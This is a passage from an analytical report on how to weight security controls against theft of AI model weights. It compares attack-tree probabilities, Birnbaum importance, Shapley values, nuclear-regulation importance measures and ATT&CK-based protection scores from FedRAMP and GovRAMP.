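In the paper's worked example, an attacker wants full control of a database server and has three routes to it. The chance of getting ordinary access to the server is about 87 percent. But all three routes end with the same difficult exploit, which has a 10 percent chance of working, so the chance of full control is only about 8.7 percent. A shared last step can limit the risk from every route through it, as D does in the theft example.

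Singhal and Ou (2011) give a larger example in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. A company has a web server, employee workstations and a database, each with one known flaw. An attacker on the internet can reach the database only through the web server or a workstation.

| Change | Chance that the attacker takes over the database | Reduction |
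|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Fix the web server | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Fix the workstations | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Block workstations from reaching the database | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Fix the database | 0 | 0.47 |

Fixing the workstations removes almost nine times as much risk as fixing the web server, even though the web server faces the internet. The web server's flaw is hard to exploit, with a 20 percent chance of success, whereas the browser flaw on the workstations works 90 percent of the time once an employee opens a malicious page. Singhal and Ou had first studied the network without the workstations. In that version, the database flaw had a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, but the chance of a takeover was only 12 percent because the attacker had to get through the web server first.

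For software flaws, Singhal and Ou converted a rating of how complicated the attack is into a probability of 0.2 for high complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. For human behavior, the user of the method has to supply the probability, such as the 0.8 chance that a careless employee visits a malicious site. Enoch and colleagues' example divides a software flaw's overall severity score by ten, which would give the web server's flaw a chance of 0.76 instead of 0.2.

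Idika and Bhargava reject the probabilities because they consider them infeasible to obtain in practice, and the severity scores because these only rank flaws. A score of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so arithmetic on the scores has no sound meaning. The objection is fair, and it is stronger for bribery and stolen drives than for software. But counting steps also relies on an estimate, usually a poor one, because it treats all steps as equally hard.

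### Two ways to ask what a step is worth

A step's *Birnbaum importance*, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the chance of theft if the step is certain to succeed minus the chance if it is certain to fail. In the calculation above, the chance of theft is 0.397 if the attacker has the credential and 0.132 if not, so A's Birnbaum importance is 0.265.

*Risk reduction* is how much the chance of theft falls when the developer closes the step. It equals the step's current chance multiplied by its Birnbaum importance. For A, that is 0.5 × 0.265 = 0.133.

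| Step | Current chance | Birnbaum importance | Risk reduction from closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (steal a credential) | 0.50 | 0.265 | 0.133 |
| B (exploit unpatched software) | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.017 |
| C (enter the main store) | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| D (send the model weights out) | 0.50 | 0.428 | 0.214 |
| E (recruit an insider) | 0.10 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| F (find an extra copy) | 0.50 | 0.128 | 0.064 |
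| G (remove a drive) | 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.039 |

G has the highest Birnbaum importance by a wide margin but comes fifth for risk reduction. Removing a drive is a complete theft, so if it were certain to succeed, the chance of theft would be 100 percent. If it were certain to fail, the thief would still have the other four routes, with a combined chance of 22.5 percent. The gap is large because no other control backs up the guards. But the guards already limit the thief to a 5 percent chance, so perfecting them would remove only that 5 percent. Perfecting D would reduce the risk more, since the attacker currently gets the file out half the time.

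An assessor who looked only at risk reduction might tell the developer that guards are a low priority, and the developer might then cut them. Birnbaum importance shows how much that mistake would raise the chance of theft. If the other steps stay the same, the chance of theft changes by a step's Birnbaum importance times the change in that step's own chance. If cutting the guards raised G from 0.05 to 0.40, the chance of theft would more than double, rising by 0.35 × 0.775, or about 27 percentage points.

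An assessor can weight a missing control by estimating the attacker's chance of success at the relevant step with and without the control, then multiplying the difference by the step's Birnbaum importance. The chance without the control is rarely 1. For example, most employees would refuse a bribe even at a company with no insider threat program.

Structural importance, a variant that Enoch and colleagues list for cases where nobody knows the probabilities, can show how much a ranking depends on the estimates. One common version takes each step in turn and counts the combinations of success and failure at the other steps in which that step decides whether the theft succeeds. The other six steps have 64 combinations. G decides the outcome in 40 of them, D in 24, E in 8, A and C in 4 each, and B and F in 2 each. This is the Birnbaum order apart from the ties, so the Birnbaum ranking here comes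 mostly from the map. The risk reduction ranking depends much more on the estimates. If G's chance were above about 23 percent instead of 5, closing G would reduce the risk more than closing D.

### An attacker who picks the cheapest route

Both measures describe an attacker who tries everything. A careful criminal is more likely to look for the easiest way in and ignore the rest. For that attacker, the assessor can add up the costs along each route, as Schneier did for his safe. Suppose step A costs 10, B 100, C 200, D 100, E 1,000, F 50 and G 2,000, in any unit that combines money, time and risk.

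| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| A-F-D | 160 |
| A-C-D | 310 |
| B-C-D | 400 |
| E-D | 1,100 |
| G | 2,000 |

The cheapest theft costs 160. A control's weight is the amount by which closing its step raises that minimum. Closing D raises it by 1,840, because only the stolen-drive route remains. Closing A raises it by 240, because the thief switches to B-C-D, and closing F raises it by 150. Closing B, C, E or G changes nothing, because the cheapest route doesn't use them.

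The zero for C is misleading, however. Once the developer has closed F, the cheapest route is A-C-D at 310, which needs C. Closing C as well removes both routes through the main store and raises the minimum from 310 to 1,100. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 could still afford a theft after the developer closed F alone, but not after it closed both. The second-person approval therefore adds nothing to the minimum cost while the forgotten copy exists, and 790 once that copy is gone.

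The zero for G has a different explanation. Removing a drive costs 2,000 because of the guards. If the developer dismissed them and the cost fell to 50, G would become the cheapest route. An assessor should therefore calculate the minimum with each existing control removed, as well as with each step closed, or the controls that work best will appear worthless.

The rule also assumes that the attacker knows the costs and chooses by them. Idika and Bhargava say an attacker might take a longer path because they don't know about the shortest one, expect defenders to be watching it, or have skills that suit another. For example, someone who knows Windows much better than Linux might take a longer path to avoid Linux machines. Costs are therefore better at predicting the path of a well-informed attacker than that of an opportunist who tries whatever is at hand.

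### Why control weights do not add

A scorecard that adds up the risk reductions for whichever controls a developer has can overstate their combined effect. In the example, the seven reductions add up to 0.556, more than twice the 0.264 chance of theft that there was to remove.

A and D show how this happens. Closing A alone reduces the chance of theft by 0.133. Closing D alone reduces it by 0.214, and so does closing both. Every route that uses the stolen credential also has to send the file out, so once D is closed, closing A adds nothing. Economists would call these two controls *substitutes*, because closing either one reduces the benefit of closing the other.

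C and F, by contrast, are *complements*, meaning that they reduce the chance of theft by more together than the sum of their separate reductions. Alone, they reduce it by 0.060 and 0.064, which adds up to 0.124, but together they reduce it by 0.167. A thief with a credential who can't enter the main store looks for the extra copy, and one who can't find the copy tries the main store, so much of the benefit appears only when the developer closes both routes.

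The web server and workstations in Singhal and Ou's network are complements too. The chance of a database takeover is 0.47. Fixing only the web server reduces it by 0.04, and fixing only the workstations reduces it by 0.35. Fixing both would reduce it to zero, because the attacker can reach the database only through one or the other.

An assessor usually works in the opposite direction, starting from a full set of controls and deducting for gaps. Substitutes and complements then have the reverse effect. Suppose a developer has closed both steps in a pair and one or both come open again:

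| Pair | Cost of the first gap alone | Cost of the second gap alone | Cost of both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D (substitutes) | 0 for A | 0.082 for D | 0.214 |
| C and F (complements) | 0.103 for C | 0.107 for F | 0.167 |

For complements, a single gap causes most of the loss, so adding the two deductions overstates it. Substitutes are more dangerous for a scorecard because adding the deductions understates the loss. The assessor would deduct nothing for a gap in the hardware keys and 0.082 for a gap in the output cap, but a developer with both gaps has lost 0.214. Better estimates can't fix this, because no fixed pair of weights can be right both for each gap alone and for the two together. D's weight would have to be 0.214 to be right alone, and A's would then have to be 0 for the pair to be right, but A alone is worth 0.133.

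Reliability engineers had the same difficulty. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and the importance of a group of them. Weights also go out of date as people act on them. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, note that operators rank components partly to decide which to make more reliable, and that improving them changes their importance. If a developer closes D because it ranks highest, the weights of A, B, C, E and F fall to zero, and only G still has any weight.

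### Sharing out the credit with the Shapley value

Some purposes do require one number per control, with the numbers adding up to a total. The usual way to get them is the Shapley value, from game theory. A control's Shapley value is how much it reduces the chance of theft when it closes its step, averaged over every order in which the developer could close the steps one at a time.

C and F alone can be ordered in two ways. If C goes first, it gets 0.060. If it goes second, it gets what it adds to F, which is 0.167 − 0.064 = 0.103. C's share is the average, 0.081. The same calculation gives F 0.086, and the two shares add up to 0.167, the reduction from closing both.

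For n controls, let v(S) be the reduction from closing every step in a set S. The Shapley value of control i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of controls in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the controls in S come before i. Seven controls have 5,040 orders but only 128 sets, so the calculation is quick. Thirty controls have more than a billion sets, and an assessor would have to average over a random sample of orders or use a shortcut.

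| Control on step | Shapley value among all seven | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.087 | 33% |
| A | 0.051 | 19% |
| G | 0.047 | 18% |
| C | 0.026 | 10% |
| F | 0.026 | 10% |
| E | 0.019 | 7% |
| B | 0.007 | 3% |

Before rounding, these values add up to 0.264, the whole chance of theft. G rises from fifth place for risk reduction to third because no other control is on its route, whereas D and A split the credit for the routes they have in common. C and F receive much less than the 0.081 and 0.086 they had as a pair, because with seven controls, D or A often comes earlier in the order and leaves less for C and F to remove. A Shapley value therefore depends on the whole list of controls, and adding one changes the values of the others.

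The shares add up to the right total only when every step is closed. For smaller groups, the sum can be far off. C and F have a combined share of 0.052, but closing just those two reduces the chance of theft by 0.167. The shares are also a poor guide to what to do next, because they average over thousands of orders that the developer will never follow, including those that start with buying the least useful control. They work better for explaining to an outsider how much of the total protection to attribute to each control.

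### How US nuclear regulation ranks safety equipment

Regulators have used importance measures to make decisions about nuclear power. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined such measures to judge how much a reactor's containment and other safety functions matter. Two decades later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let plants use them to decide which equipment needs the strictest care.

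The problem resembled the assessor's. US rules sorted equipment into "safety-related" and everything else, and the safety-related part carried extra obligations. The notice of the new rule in the Federal Register (2004) calls these "special treatment requirements" and explains that they give greater assurance that the equipment will work in an accident. But the old sorting didn't measure how much each item contributed to safety. The 2004 rule, which plants may choose to follow, adds a second division by safety significance:

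| | Significant for safety | Of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related on the old list | Keeps its special treatment | Loses special treatment but must still work |
| Not safety-related on the old list | Gets attention for the functions that matter | No special treatment |

In a 2006 guide, the NRC accepted an industry method for making this division, with some clarifications. The method starts from a computer model of how accidents happen at the plant and calculates two figures for each component. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from minimal cut sets that include the component. Risk achievement worth is how many times larger the risk would be if the component had definitely failed. A component is a candidate for the significant group if either its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2.

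A third threshold deals with backups. If three valves do the same job, losing one may hardly matter, so each looks unimportant by itself. The method therefore also considers a single cause disabling the whole group, and flags the group if that would multiply the risk by more than 20. In its example, the failure of one valve multiplies the risk by at most 1.7, which is below the threshold, but the failure of all three to open multiplies it by 54. An assessor could apply the same test to groups of security controls that back each other up.

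The nuclear thresholds would not transfer to the theft example. Even B, the least important step, is on a route with a 4 percent chance of success, which is about 15 percent of the total and thirty times the nuclear threshold, so all seven controls would count as significant. Only G would pass the doubling test, with a factor of 3.8, while E would just miss with 1.99. No step could score higher than G, because a chance of 26.4 percent can only grow 3.8-fold before theft is certain. Doubling is a useful test when the starting risk is tiny, as it is for a reactor with a one in 100,000 chance of core damage per year.

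The NRC requires a panel at the plant to weigh the numbers together with operating experience, safety margins and whether several layers of protection remain. If the plant has no full risk model for a hazard such as fire, it may use a simpler analysis, but it cannot then relax the treatment of any equipment on which that analysis relies. The plant must also test whether relaxing the treatment of all the low-ranked equipment at once would raise the risk too much, which guards against judging substitutes one at a time.

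Experts have disagreed about how much the choice of measure matters. A contractor's report for the NRC ranked maintenance work by cut sets and by risk reduction, and found similar results as long as the analyst used appropriate criteria. Industry guidance for a separate NRC rule on maintenance says the measures should be expected to pick out different equipment, and has the panel look at three of them. In a 2000 letter from the NRC's reactor safety advisers, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* recommended a project to identify the limits of each approach and give the panels guidance. The 2006 guide, which the NRC issued for trial use, is still the current version. The NRC reviewed it in June 2025 and noted issues for future consideration.

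The precedent supports adding a risk ranking to a checklist, using more than one measure, and leaving the final decision to people. It gives less support to the probabilities an assessor would have to use. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from years of records, and reinforcing a pump doesn't change how often that happens. Thieves, however, adapt to new defenses, and few thefts of model weights are on record. The maintenance rule doesn't even cover the plants' own security equipment, which falls under separate regulations.

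### Which rule for which question

The rules give different rankings mainly because they answer different questions.

| Question | Rule | Highest in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which control acts on the most routes, if only the map is available? | Route count | D, on 4 of 5 |
| Where would a change in the attacker's chance matter most? | Birnbaum importance | G, 0.775 |
| Which single step should the developer close next? | Risk reduction | D, 0.214 |
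| What makes theft dearer for an attacker who picks the easiest way? | Cheapest route | D, raising the minimum by 1,840 |
| How much of the total protection should each control get credit for? | Shapley value | D, 33% |

D ranks first in four of the rows partly because the calculations treat the cap as stopping the transfer completely, whereas a real cap only slows it.

The assessor's original question was how much a particular developer's gaps matter, and none of these rules answers it directly. To answer it, the assessor should put all the gaps into the map together, calculate the chance of theft or the cheapest route, and compare it with the result when the controls are in place. This takes one more calculation and avoids summing weights that aren't additive. The assessor can then use the separate weights to explain the result and show which gap to close first. If an assessor can publish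 only two of the weights, the best pair is risk reduction and Birnbaum importance, which together show a developer which controls to improve and which it most needs to keep working.

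## Taking control weights from ATT&amp;CK-based scores

All of these rules need a map of the developer's own systems, and most also need estimates of how likely or costly each step is. An assessor can skip both by giving more weight to controls that counter more attacker techniques. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, publishes a catalogue of techniques called ATT&CK. Other groups have worked out which controls counter them, so the assessor only has to look up how many techniques each control counters.

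### Two catalogues of attacks

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue records what attackers have done in real intrusions. It sorts their actions by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at that point, and lists the techniques used to achieve each one. In an example from GovRAMP, a nonprofit that checks the security of cloud products for state and local governments, an attacker sends a phishing email (the tactic is Initial Access), the victim opens the attachment (Execution), and the attacker moves to other machines (Lateral Movement) and copies data out (Exfiltration). Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques, and some appear under several tactics. ATT&CK also lists mitigations, which are general kinds of defense against particular techniques.

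MITRE keeps a companion catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. It covers actions outside ATT&CK's scope, such as model extraction through queries, and includes both real incidents and attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. None of the control scores described below uses ATLAS. This omission matters little for an OC3 attacker, because RAND's experts thought such an attacker very unlikely to succeed at model extraction, but it matters more for state attackers.

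### Linking controls to techniques

NIST SP 800-53 describes what an organization should do, but not which attacks each control counters. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by MITRE, has published a mapping from those controls to ATT&CK techniques. The mapping's summary page, *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*, reports more than 6,300 links.

The mappers read an ATT&CK mitigation, reviewed the techniques it counters, looked for NIST controls that would implement the mitigation, and recorded a link between each suitable control and technique.

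The number of links varies a lot between families of controls. For ATT&CK version 8.2, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists 1,075 links for 18 access control measures and 946 for eight configuration management measures, or about 60 and 118 links per measure. An assessor who simply counted links would therefore rate the average configuration management measure about twice as important as the average access control measure. The count also depends on the edition of the mapping. Another edition gives 1,328 links for 18 access control measures, nearly a quarter more.

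A control with no links is not necessarily useless, because the mappers left many controls out on purpose. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* gives the reasons:

- **Policies and procedures** are out because they don't technically block anything. Version 1.3 of the mapping removed the links for the policy control that opens each family.
- **Monitoring that only watches attackers** is out. Incident monitoring therefore has no links, but vulnerability scanning does, because it can lead someone to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it.
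- **Non-technical protection** is out. Blocking USB devices counts, but putting the system in a locked room doesn't.
- **Techniques used before the attacker gets in**, such as reconnaissance, are out too.

These decisions exclude whole families of controls, including physical protection, personnel security, audit, incident response and program management. The exclusions suit the Center's purpose, which was to show which technical measures mitigate which techniques. But if someone uses the number of links to measure importance, the excluded controls will wrongly appear unimportant.

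The NIST mapping also doesn't grade the strength of its links. The Center does grade the security features of some commercial platforms, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Its *Scoring Rubric* rates how well a feature protects against, detects or responds to a technique, but it doesn't cover the NIST mapping. To turn the NIST links into control weights, someone had to judge how strong each one was.

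### FedRAMP's protection values

FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, made that judgment with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) traces the work to a 2017 study of whether agencies could approve cloud services more flexibly. The study concluded that they could, provided there was a defensible way to decide which controls mattered most.

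FedRAMP took its method from .govCAR, a CISA program that scores security products by the attacks they counter. That program copied one at the Defense Department. The first round of scoring used a National Security Agency catalogue of more than 200 techniques and took almost a year. When NIST revised its controls in 2020, the team switched to ATT&CK version 8.2 and had 686 pairs of tactics and techniques to consider. To save time, it started from the Center's mapping. For controls the mapping didn't cover, the team took links from a related control or searched for techniques the control would mitigate. Enhancements, which are optional additions to a control, either inherited the main control's score or got an updated one.

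The team first split each control into its requirements, called control items. For every technique, experts from several agencies rated how well each item protects against it, detects it and responds to it as Limited, Moderate or Significant. Items that only define or document something were instead marked as applicable or not. The experts exchanged scores and arguments until they agreed, a form of the Delphi method.

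FedRAMP then combined the ratings into a *protection value*. Written out from its description, the calculation for one item is

PV = Σ h(t) × [0.4 P(t) + 0.3 D(t) + 0.3 R(t)],

where the sum runs over all techniques t. P, D and R are the numbers that stand for the item's protect, detect and respond ratings against that technique. The multiplier h(t) is the technique's value on a "heat map" supplied by CISA, so that a control earns more for countering the techniques that CISA considers most pressing. FedRAMP describes the aim as countering the most prevalent threats, but the white paper doesn't explain how CISA arrived at the individual heat values.

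Suppose the grades limited, moderate and significant are worth 1, 2 and 3 points (these numbers are invented). An item that provides significant protection against a technique with a heat value of 2, and limited detection of it, scores 2 × (0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) = 3 points. If the item also provides moderate detection of a second technique with a heat value of 1, that adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, for a total of 3.6.

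FedRAMP scores a whole control by adding each different value among its items' scores once. Its example is AC-2, the control on managing user accounts, which has 11 items. Eight of them score 63.25 and three score 20.63, so the control gets 63.25 + 20.63 = 83.88. Adding all 11 scores would have given 567.89. This rule avoids one fault of plain counting, since a control doesn't gain weight just because it is divided into more parts.

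But the same fault also occurs on the attackers' side. In version 8.2, ATT&CK listed the use of valid accounts under four tactics, so this one technique made up four of the 686 pairs. A control that counters it could receive credit four times because of how MITRE arranged the catalogue.

### Which controls came out on top

*Threat-Based Methodology*, a series of posts by the security vendor Devo about the government's results, reports that protection values ranged from 0 to 208.86. CM-6, which requires an organization to configure its systems as restrictively as their work allows, scored highest. The posts also place AU-6 (the review of audit records) and several of its enhancements near the top. The eighth control scored 28.56 points below the seventh. Devo sells tools for analyzing audit records and noted that all of the top seven controls related to its product, but the values come from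 the government's scoring.

It makes sense for configuration to score highly, because many techniques rely on a service that should have been off or a permission that was too broad. The weight of audit review depended mostly on how each group chose to treat detection. The Center had excluded the whole audit family because reviewing records detects attacks but doesn't stop them. FedRAMP gave detection and response a combined 60 percent of the score, and the same family moved from no links to the top of the list. Both choices are defensible, since a good log review can reveal almost any technique but doesn't block it.

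Inheritance may also have raised the enhancements' scores. If an enhancement takes its parent's score, one activity can fill several places near the top, and an assessor who adds up the values would count that activity several times.

FedRAMP also wanted to score whole systems. An assessor marks each item as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied," calculates how much of each control is in place, and groups the controls into 16 capabilities. In the white paper's example, a provider has 73 percent of account management in place, 80 percent of separation of duties and 100 percent of least privilege, which gives 84 percent for the capability they support. This is the plain average of the three, so the protection values seem to make no difference when the control scores are combined.

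The values influenced what FedRAMP requires. FedRAMP used the threat-based method to prepare the new sets of required controls it released on May 30, 2023, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained*. *Understanding the New FedRAMP Rev 5 Baselines*, by the security assessment firm A-LIGN, says FedRAMP used the method to decide which controls to add to NIST's own lists. The white paper also suggested that assessors could check only the controls whose values exceed a threshold.

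### GovRAMP's Security Snapshot

GovRAMP, known until recently as StateRAMP, goes further by scoring individual companies. Its Security Snapshot is an early check for cloud providers that aren't ready for a full audit. According to the *Security Assessment Framework* (2026) that GovRAMP's board adopted in April, the Snapshot covers the 40 most impactful controls, judged by their ATT&CK protection values. GovRAMP picks these from the controls it already requires for its "Ready" status.

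A provider uploads evidence, GovRAMP's staff review it, and about three weeks later the provider receives a private score. GovRAMP's *Single Security Snapshot* says the score is a percentage that weights each control by its protection value. A guide by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that controls such as malicious code protection and configuration settings carry more weight.

GovRAMP doesn't describe the scoring consistently, though. *Progressing Security Snapshot Program*, the page for the ongoing version of the service, says scores depend on how much a control helps a provider advance toward verification, how much it affects overall security, and how much GovRAMP's staff can see. A provider earns more points for running its product on infrastructure that GovRAMP has already approved, and may earn extra points for penetration tests, staff training or following another recognized framework.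 Some of these are sensible to reward, but they are not protection values. GovRAMP also publishes a matrix of the Snapshot controls that explains the calculation, which is the place to start for a provider who wants to know how many points it will lose for a gap.

Since January 1, 2026, a product must score above zero before GovRAMP lists it publicly as making progress, and providers in the ongoing program must improve between quarterly reports or face an escalation process that can end in removal from the list. Texas gives enrolled products a provisional status under its own cloud security program. GovRAMP says participants improve their control performance by 40 to 60 percent in the first year, which shows that providers respond to the score but not that attacks on them succeed less often. AWS advises newcomers to start with the highest-weighted controls, as GovRAMP intends, but a company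 that only wanted a higher score would do the same.

### Starting from attacks, and looking for choke points

The Community Defense Model, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), counts only the ATT&CK techniques used in common types of attack. Version 2.0, published in 2021, covers five types, including ransomware, targeted intrusions and misuse by insiders, and checks which measures on CIS's own list defend against the techniques used in each. The most basic group of measures defended against 77 percent of the techniques used across the five types, and the full list defended against 91 percent. The most effective single measure was a process for secure configuration, much like FedRAMP's first choice. The agreement is reassuring, but the two results aren't independent, because both rely on ATT&CK version 8.2 and on links between its techniques and controls.

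CIS's approach has an advantage for model weights, because an assessor could define "theft of a very large file by an OC3 attacker" as an attack type and ignore every technique that doesn't belong to it. This follows RAND's practice of naming the attacker first. But defending against 91 percent of techniques doesn't mean stopping 91 percent of attacks, because a thief can switch to a technique that isn't covered.

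The Center for Threat-Informed Defense came closest to route-based weighting in its *Top ATT&CK Techniques* project (2022). It ranks techniques instead of controls, by three criteria:

- *Prevalence* is how often attackers have used the technique.
- *Choke point* is how far other techniques converge on it or branch out from it, so that stopping it would disrupt many attacks.
- *Actionability* is how many published ways there are to detect or mitigate it.

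The choke point score is based on the same property that makes step D so important in the theft example. But the Center's scores describe attacks in general. Whether a step is a choke point at a particular developer depends on which machines are connected to each other and where the copies of the weights are. A forgotten second connection to the internet could remove a choke point, and the published ranking would not change.

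Actionability is useful to a security team choosing its next project, but less so to an assessor. A technique with few known defenses scores low on actionability, but a thief may rely on it because it has so few.

### Trying the shortcut on stolen model weights

These scores were built for federal agencies and ordinary companies, which mostly need to resist attacks that everyone faces. An assessor who applies them to model weights runs into several problems, only some of which better ratings could fix.

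**Order and alternatives.** Adding up the techniques a control blocks treats each one as a separate danger, but on a route some techniques are alternatives and others are steps the attacker needs in sequence. Suppose there are ten ways to steal a staff credential, and a control blocks nine. It scores nine tenths of the available credit, but a thief who knows the tenth way can still steal the credential. Now suppose a thief needs five techniques in a row. A control that blocks all five scores five times as much as one that blocks only the last, although either would stop the theft.

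ATT&CK also lists more techniques for stealing credentials than for getting data out, so a count of techniques will, other things being equal, favor controls at step A of the example over controls at step D. The map ranks them in the opposite order because closing D reduced the chance of theft more than closing A did.

**The value of detection.** With equal ratings, a control that only detects and responds scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 under FedRAMP's formula, while one that only prevents scores 0.4. This may be reasonable for an agency that can shut out an intruder and restore its systems from backups. For stolen model weights, an alarm is useful only if it goes off before the copy is complete, and the formula doesn't account for that timing. The formula also gives a control 0.3 for detection even if nobody responds.

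**Physical and human routes.** The Center's mapping has no links for the controls on steps E (recruiting an insider) and G (removing a drive), because NIST places insider threat programs under program management and guards under physical protection, and the mapping excludes both families. Yet G had the highest Birnbaum importance of the seven steps, and E had the third highest. FedRAMP's team scored controls that the mapping had left out, and controls from some of the excluded families, such as audit and incident response, made GovRAMP's top 40. But the nine families that AWS lists in the top 40 don't include physical protection, personnel security or program management.

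The omission is understandable for the Snapshot, because a company that rents space in Amazon's cloud relies on Amazon to guard the building, which leaves little to check at the company itself. An AI developer that runs its own data centers has to guard them itself. If an assessor copied the Snapshot's list, that developer could score 100 percent with no one guarding its data centers.

**ATT&CK-based scores can miss attacks that nobody has published.** *Threat modeling for optimal enterprise protections against known cybersecurity threats*, which proposes research with a similar scoring method, describes that method as covering all threats "previously observed in the wild." GovRAMP likewise presents ATT&CK's focus on real rather than hypothetical behavior as a strength. It is one for common crime, but the most capable state operations are the least likely to end up in a public catalogue.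 RAND allowed for them in its list of attack vectors by relying partly on its experts' word.

If heat values follow prevalence, they make the bias stronger, because a technique that a state used once against a very valuable target would count for almost nothing. But state attackers also send phishing emails and log in with stolen passwords when that is enough, so ordinary techniques deserve weight at every attacker level. The scores are most defensible for attackers up to OC3 and become less so at higher levels.

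A link between a control and a technique means that the control can help. The Center counts vulnerability scanning as a mitigation because it can lead to a repair, so the link assumes that someone makes the repair. *Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary TTPs, Revision 2* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues), which maps a related set of controls to ATT&CK, describes the effects as "potential" and dependent on an organization tailoring, implementing and using the controls properly. FedRAMP's grades also estimate how strong the effect is, but they describe a typical good implementation, so they can't show whether a particular developer's output cap is low enough to stop a terabyte file.

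Better data could improve the ratings, the heat values and the coverage of physical attacks. It would not fix the first problem, because no list of techniques shows how a particular developer's machines are connected.

### The case for the same imperfect score for everyone

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer the shortcut. Experts have already argued over FedRAMP's values, and everyone can now use the result. Two assessors who agree on which controls a developer has will take the same weights from the table, and the developer can check them. When assessors draw their own maps for each developer, they have to settle the same kinds of disagreement every time, and developers with more persuasive staff may get more favorable maps.

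Before scoring anything, FedRAMP also standardized the values that many NIST controls leave for the organization to fill in, such as how quickly it must do something. Agencies had been choosing different values, so each had to decide for itself whether another's were acceptable. The FedRAMP team studied the values in use and settled on a common set. GovRAMP's rules contain similar fixed numbers. According to AWS, providers must fix flaws within 30 days of an update's release and keep logs for at least a year. An assessor of AI developers could also set specific values, whatever method supplies the control weights, because "requires hardware keys" is too vague to score without specifying which accounts need them.

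The reply is strongest when the organizations being compared are similar. Two web services that rent the same kind of cloud infrastructure face roughly the same routes, so an average control weight will be close to right for both. The reply is weaker for AI developers, which may keep their model weights in one isolated enclave or in a dozen research clusters. A fixed score is the same for both layouts, and the resulting error favors the developer with the worse one.

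Scores can also differ when everyone uses the same weights, because someone still had to decide which techniques each control counters, and analysts don't always label techniques the same way. Fixed values also go out of date. FedRAMP's white paper scored version 8.2 of ATT&CK, and the Center has published its mapping for four later versions, up to 14.1. FedRAMP expected to hold more scoring sessions as the threats and NIST's controls changed. Once it does, a provider's score can change even if its security hasn't.

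Published scores are a reasonable stopgap for weighting a developer's network controls when nobody has time to map the routes to its model weights. They shouldn't be used to judge how much a missing guard or an extra copy of the model weights matters.

### Using ATT&CK to label the map

An assessor who has drawn the routes can still get a lot from ATT&CK by using its techniques to name the steps. The Center recommends much the same order in *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*. The analyst maps how data moves through the system, identifies the critical parts, uses an attack tree or a similar method to work out what could go wrong, and then looks for ATT&CK techniques that could be used against those parts.

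For the theft example, the labels might look like this:

| Step | Closest ATT&CK technique | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A: steal a credential | Phishing, or Brute Force | Good |
| B: exploit unpatched software | Exploit Public-Facing Application, or Exploitation of Remote Services | Good |
| C: enter the main store | Valid Accounts | Partial, since it leaves out the second person's approval |
| D: send the model weights out | Exfiltration Over Web Service, or a similar technique | Good |
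| E: recruit an insider | None | Only what the insider does afterward has a label |
| F: find an extra copy | Data from Network Shared Drive | Good if the copy is on a shared drive |
| G: remove a drive | Exfiltration Over Physical Medium | Partial, since it mainly describes copying data onto a device |

A step with several labels may combine alternative methods. If an attacker can achieve A by phishing or by guessing, a control that stops only phishing doesn't fully block the step. The assessor should either split the step or record that the control covers only part of it. A step without a label, such as E, stays on the map at full weight and needs evidence from another source, such as RAND's vectors.

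The labels also help the assessor find controls and tests. For each technique, the Center's mapping lists NIST controls that may help, and the assessor can check whether the developer has them and whether they work at that step. ATT&CK's entries can also show how attackers get around a defense. In one technique, Data Transfer Size Limits, the attacker sends data in small pieces to avoid setting off an alarm. A test of the cap at step D should therefore include a slow transfer in many parts, which a limit on the total rate would catch but a limit on the size of each file would not.

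The assessor can then use protection values to check the map. GovRAMP includes repairing software flaws in its top 40 controls, but the software updates at step B got the lowest weight in the example under almost every rule. The assessor should find out why. The low weight may be justified, for instance because the network design keeps the unpatched machine away from the extra copy. Or the map may be missing a route. The map in the example has no step for a flaw in outside code that the developer built into its own software.

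## Scoring partial gaps when an attacker chains them

The calculations so far mostly treated a control as either closing its step or leaving it open, but most of the gaps an assessor finds are partial. A scorecard usually gives an incomplete control partial credit, such as 0.9 points for one that is 90% complete, and adds up the points. The total can be badly wrong, because a thief can go through the missing tenth of one control and then through the missing tenth of the next.

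### Gaps in coverage, strength and speed

Suppose hardware keys protect 900 of a developer's 1,000 staff accounts, leaving a gap in *coverage*. This gives 90 percent protection against a thief who tries only one account, chosen at random. A thief who keeps trying accounts at random has a 90 percent chance of reaching an unprotected one within about 22 tries, and a thief who can tell in advance which accounts lack a key needs only one try.

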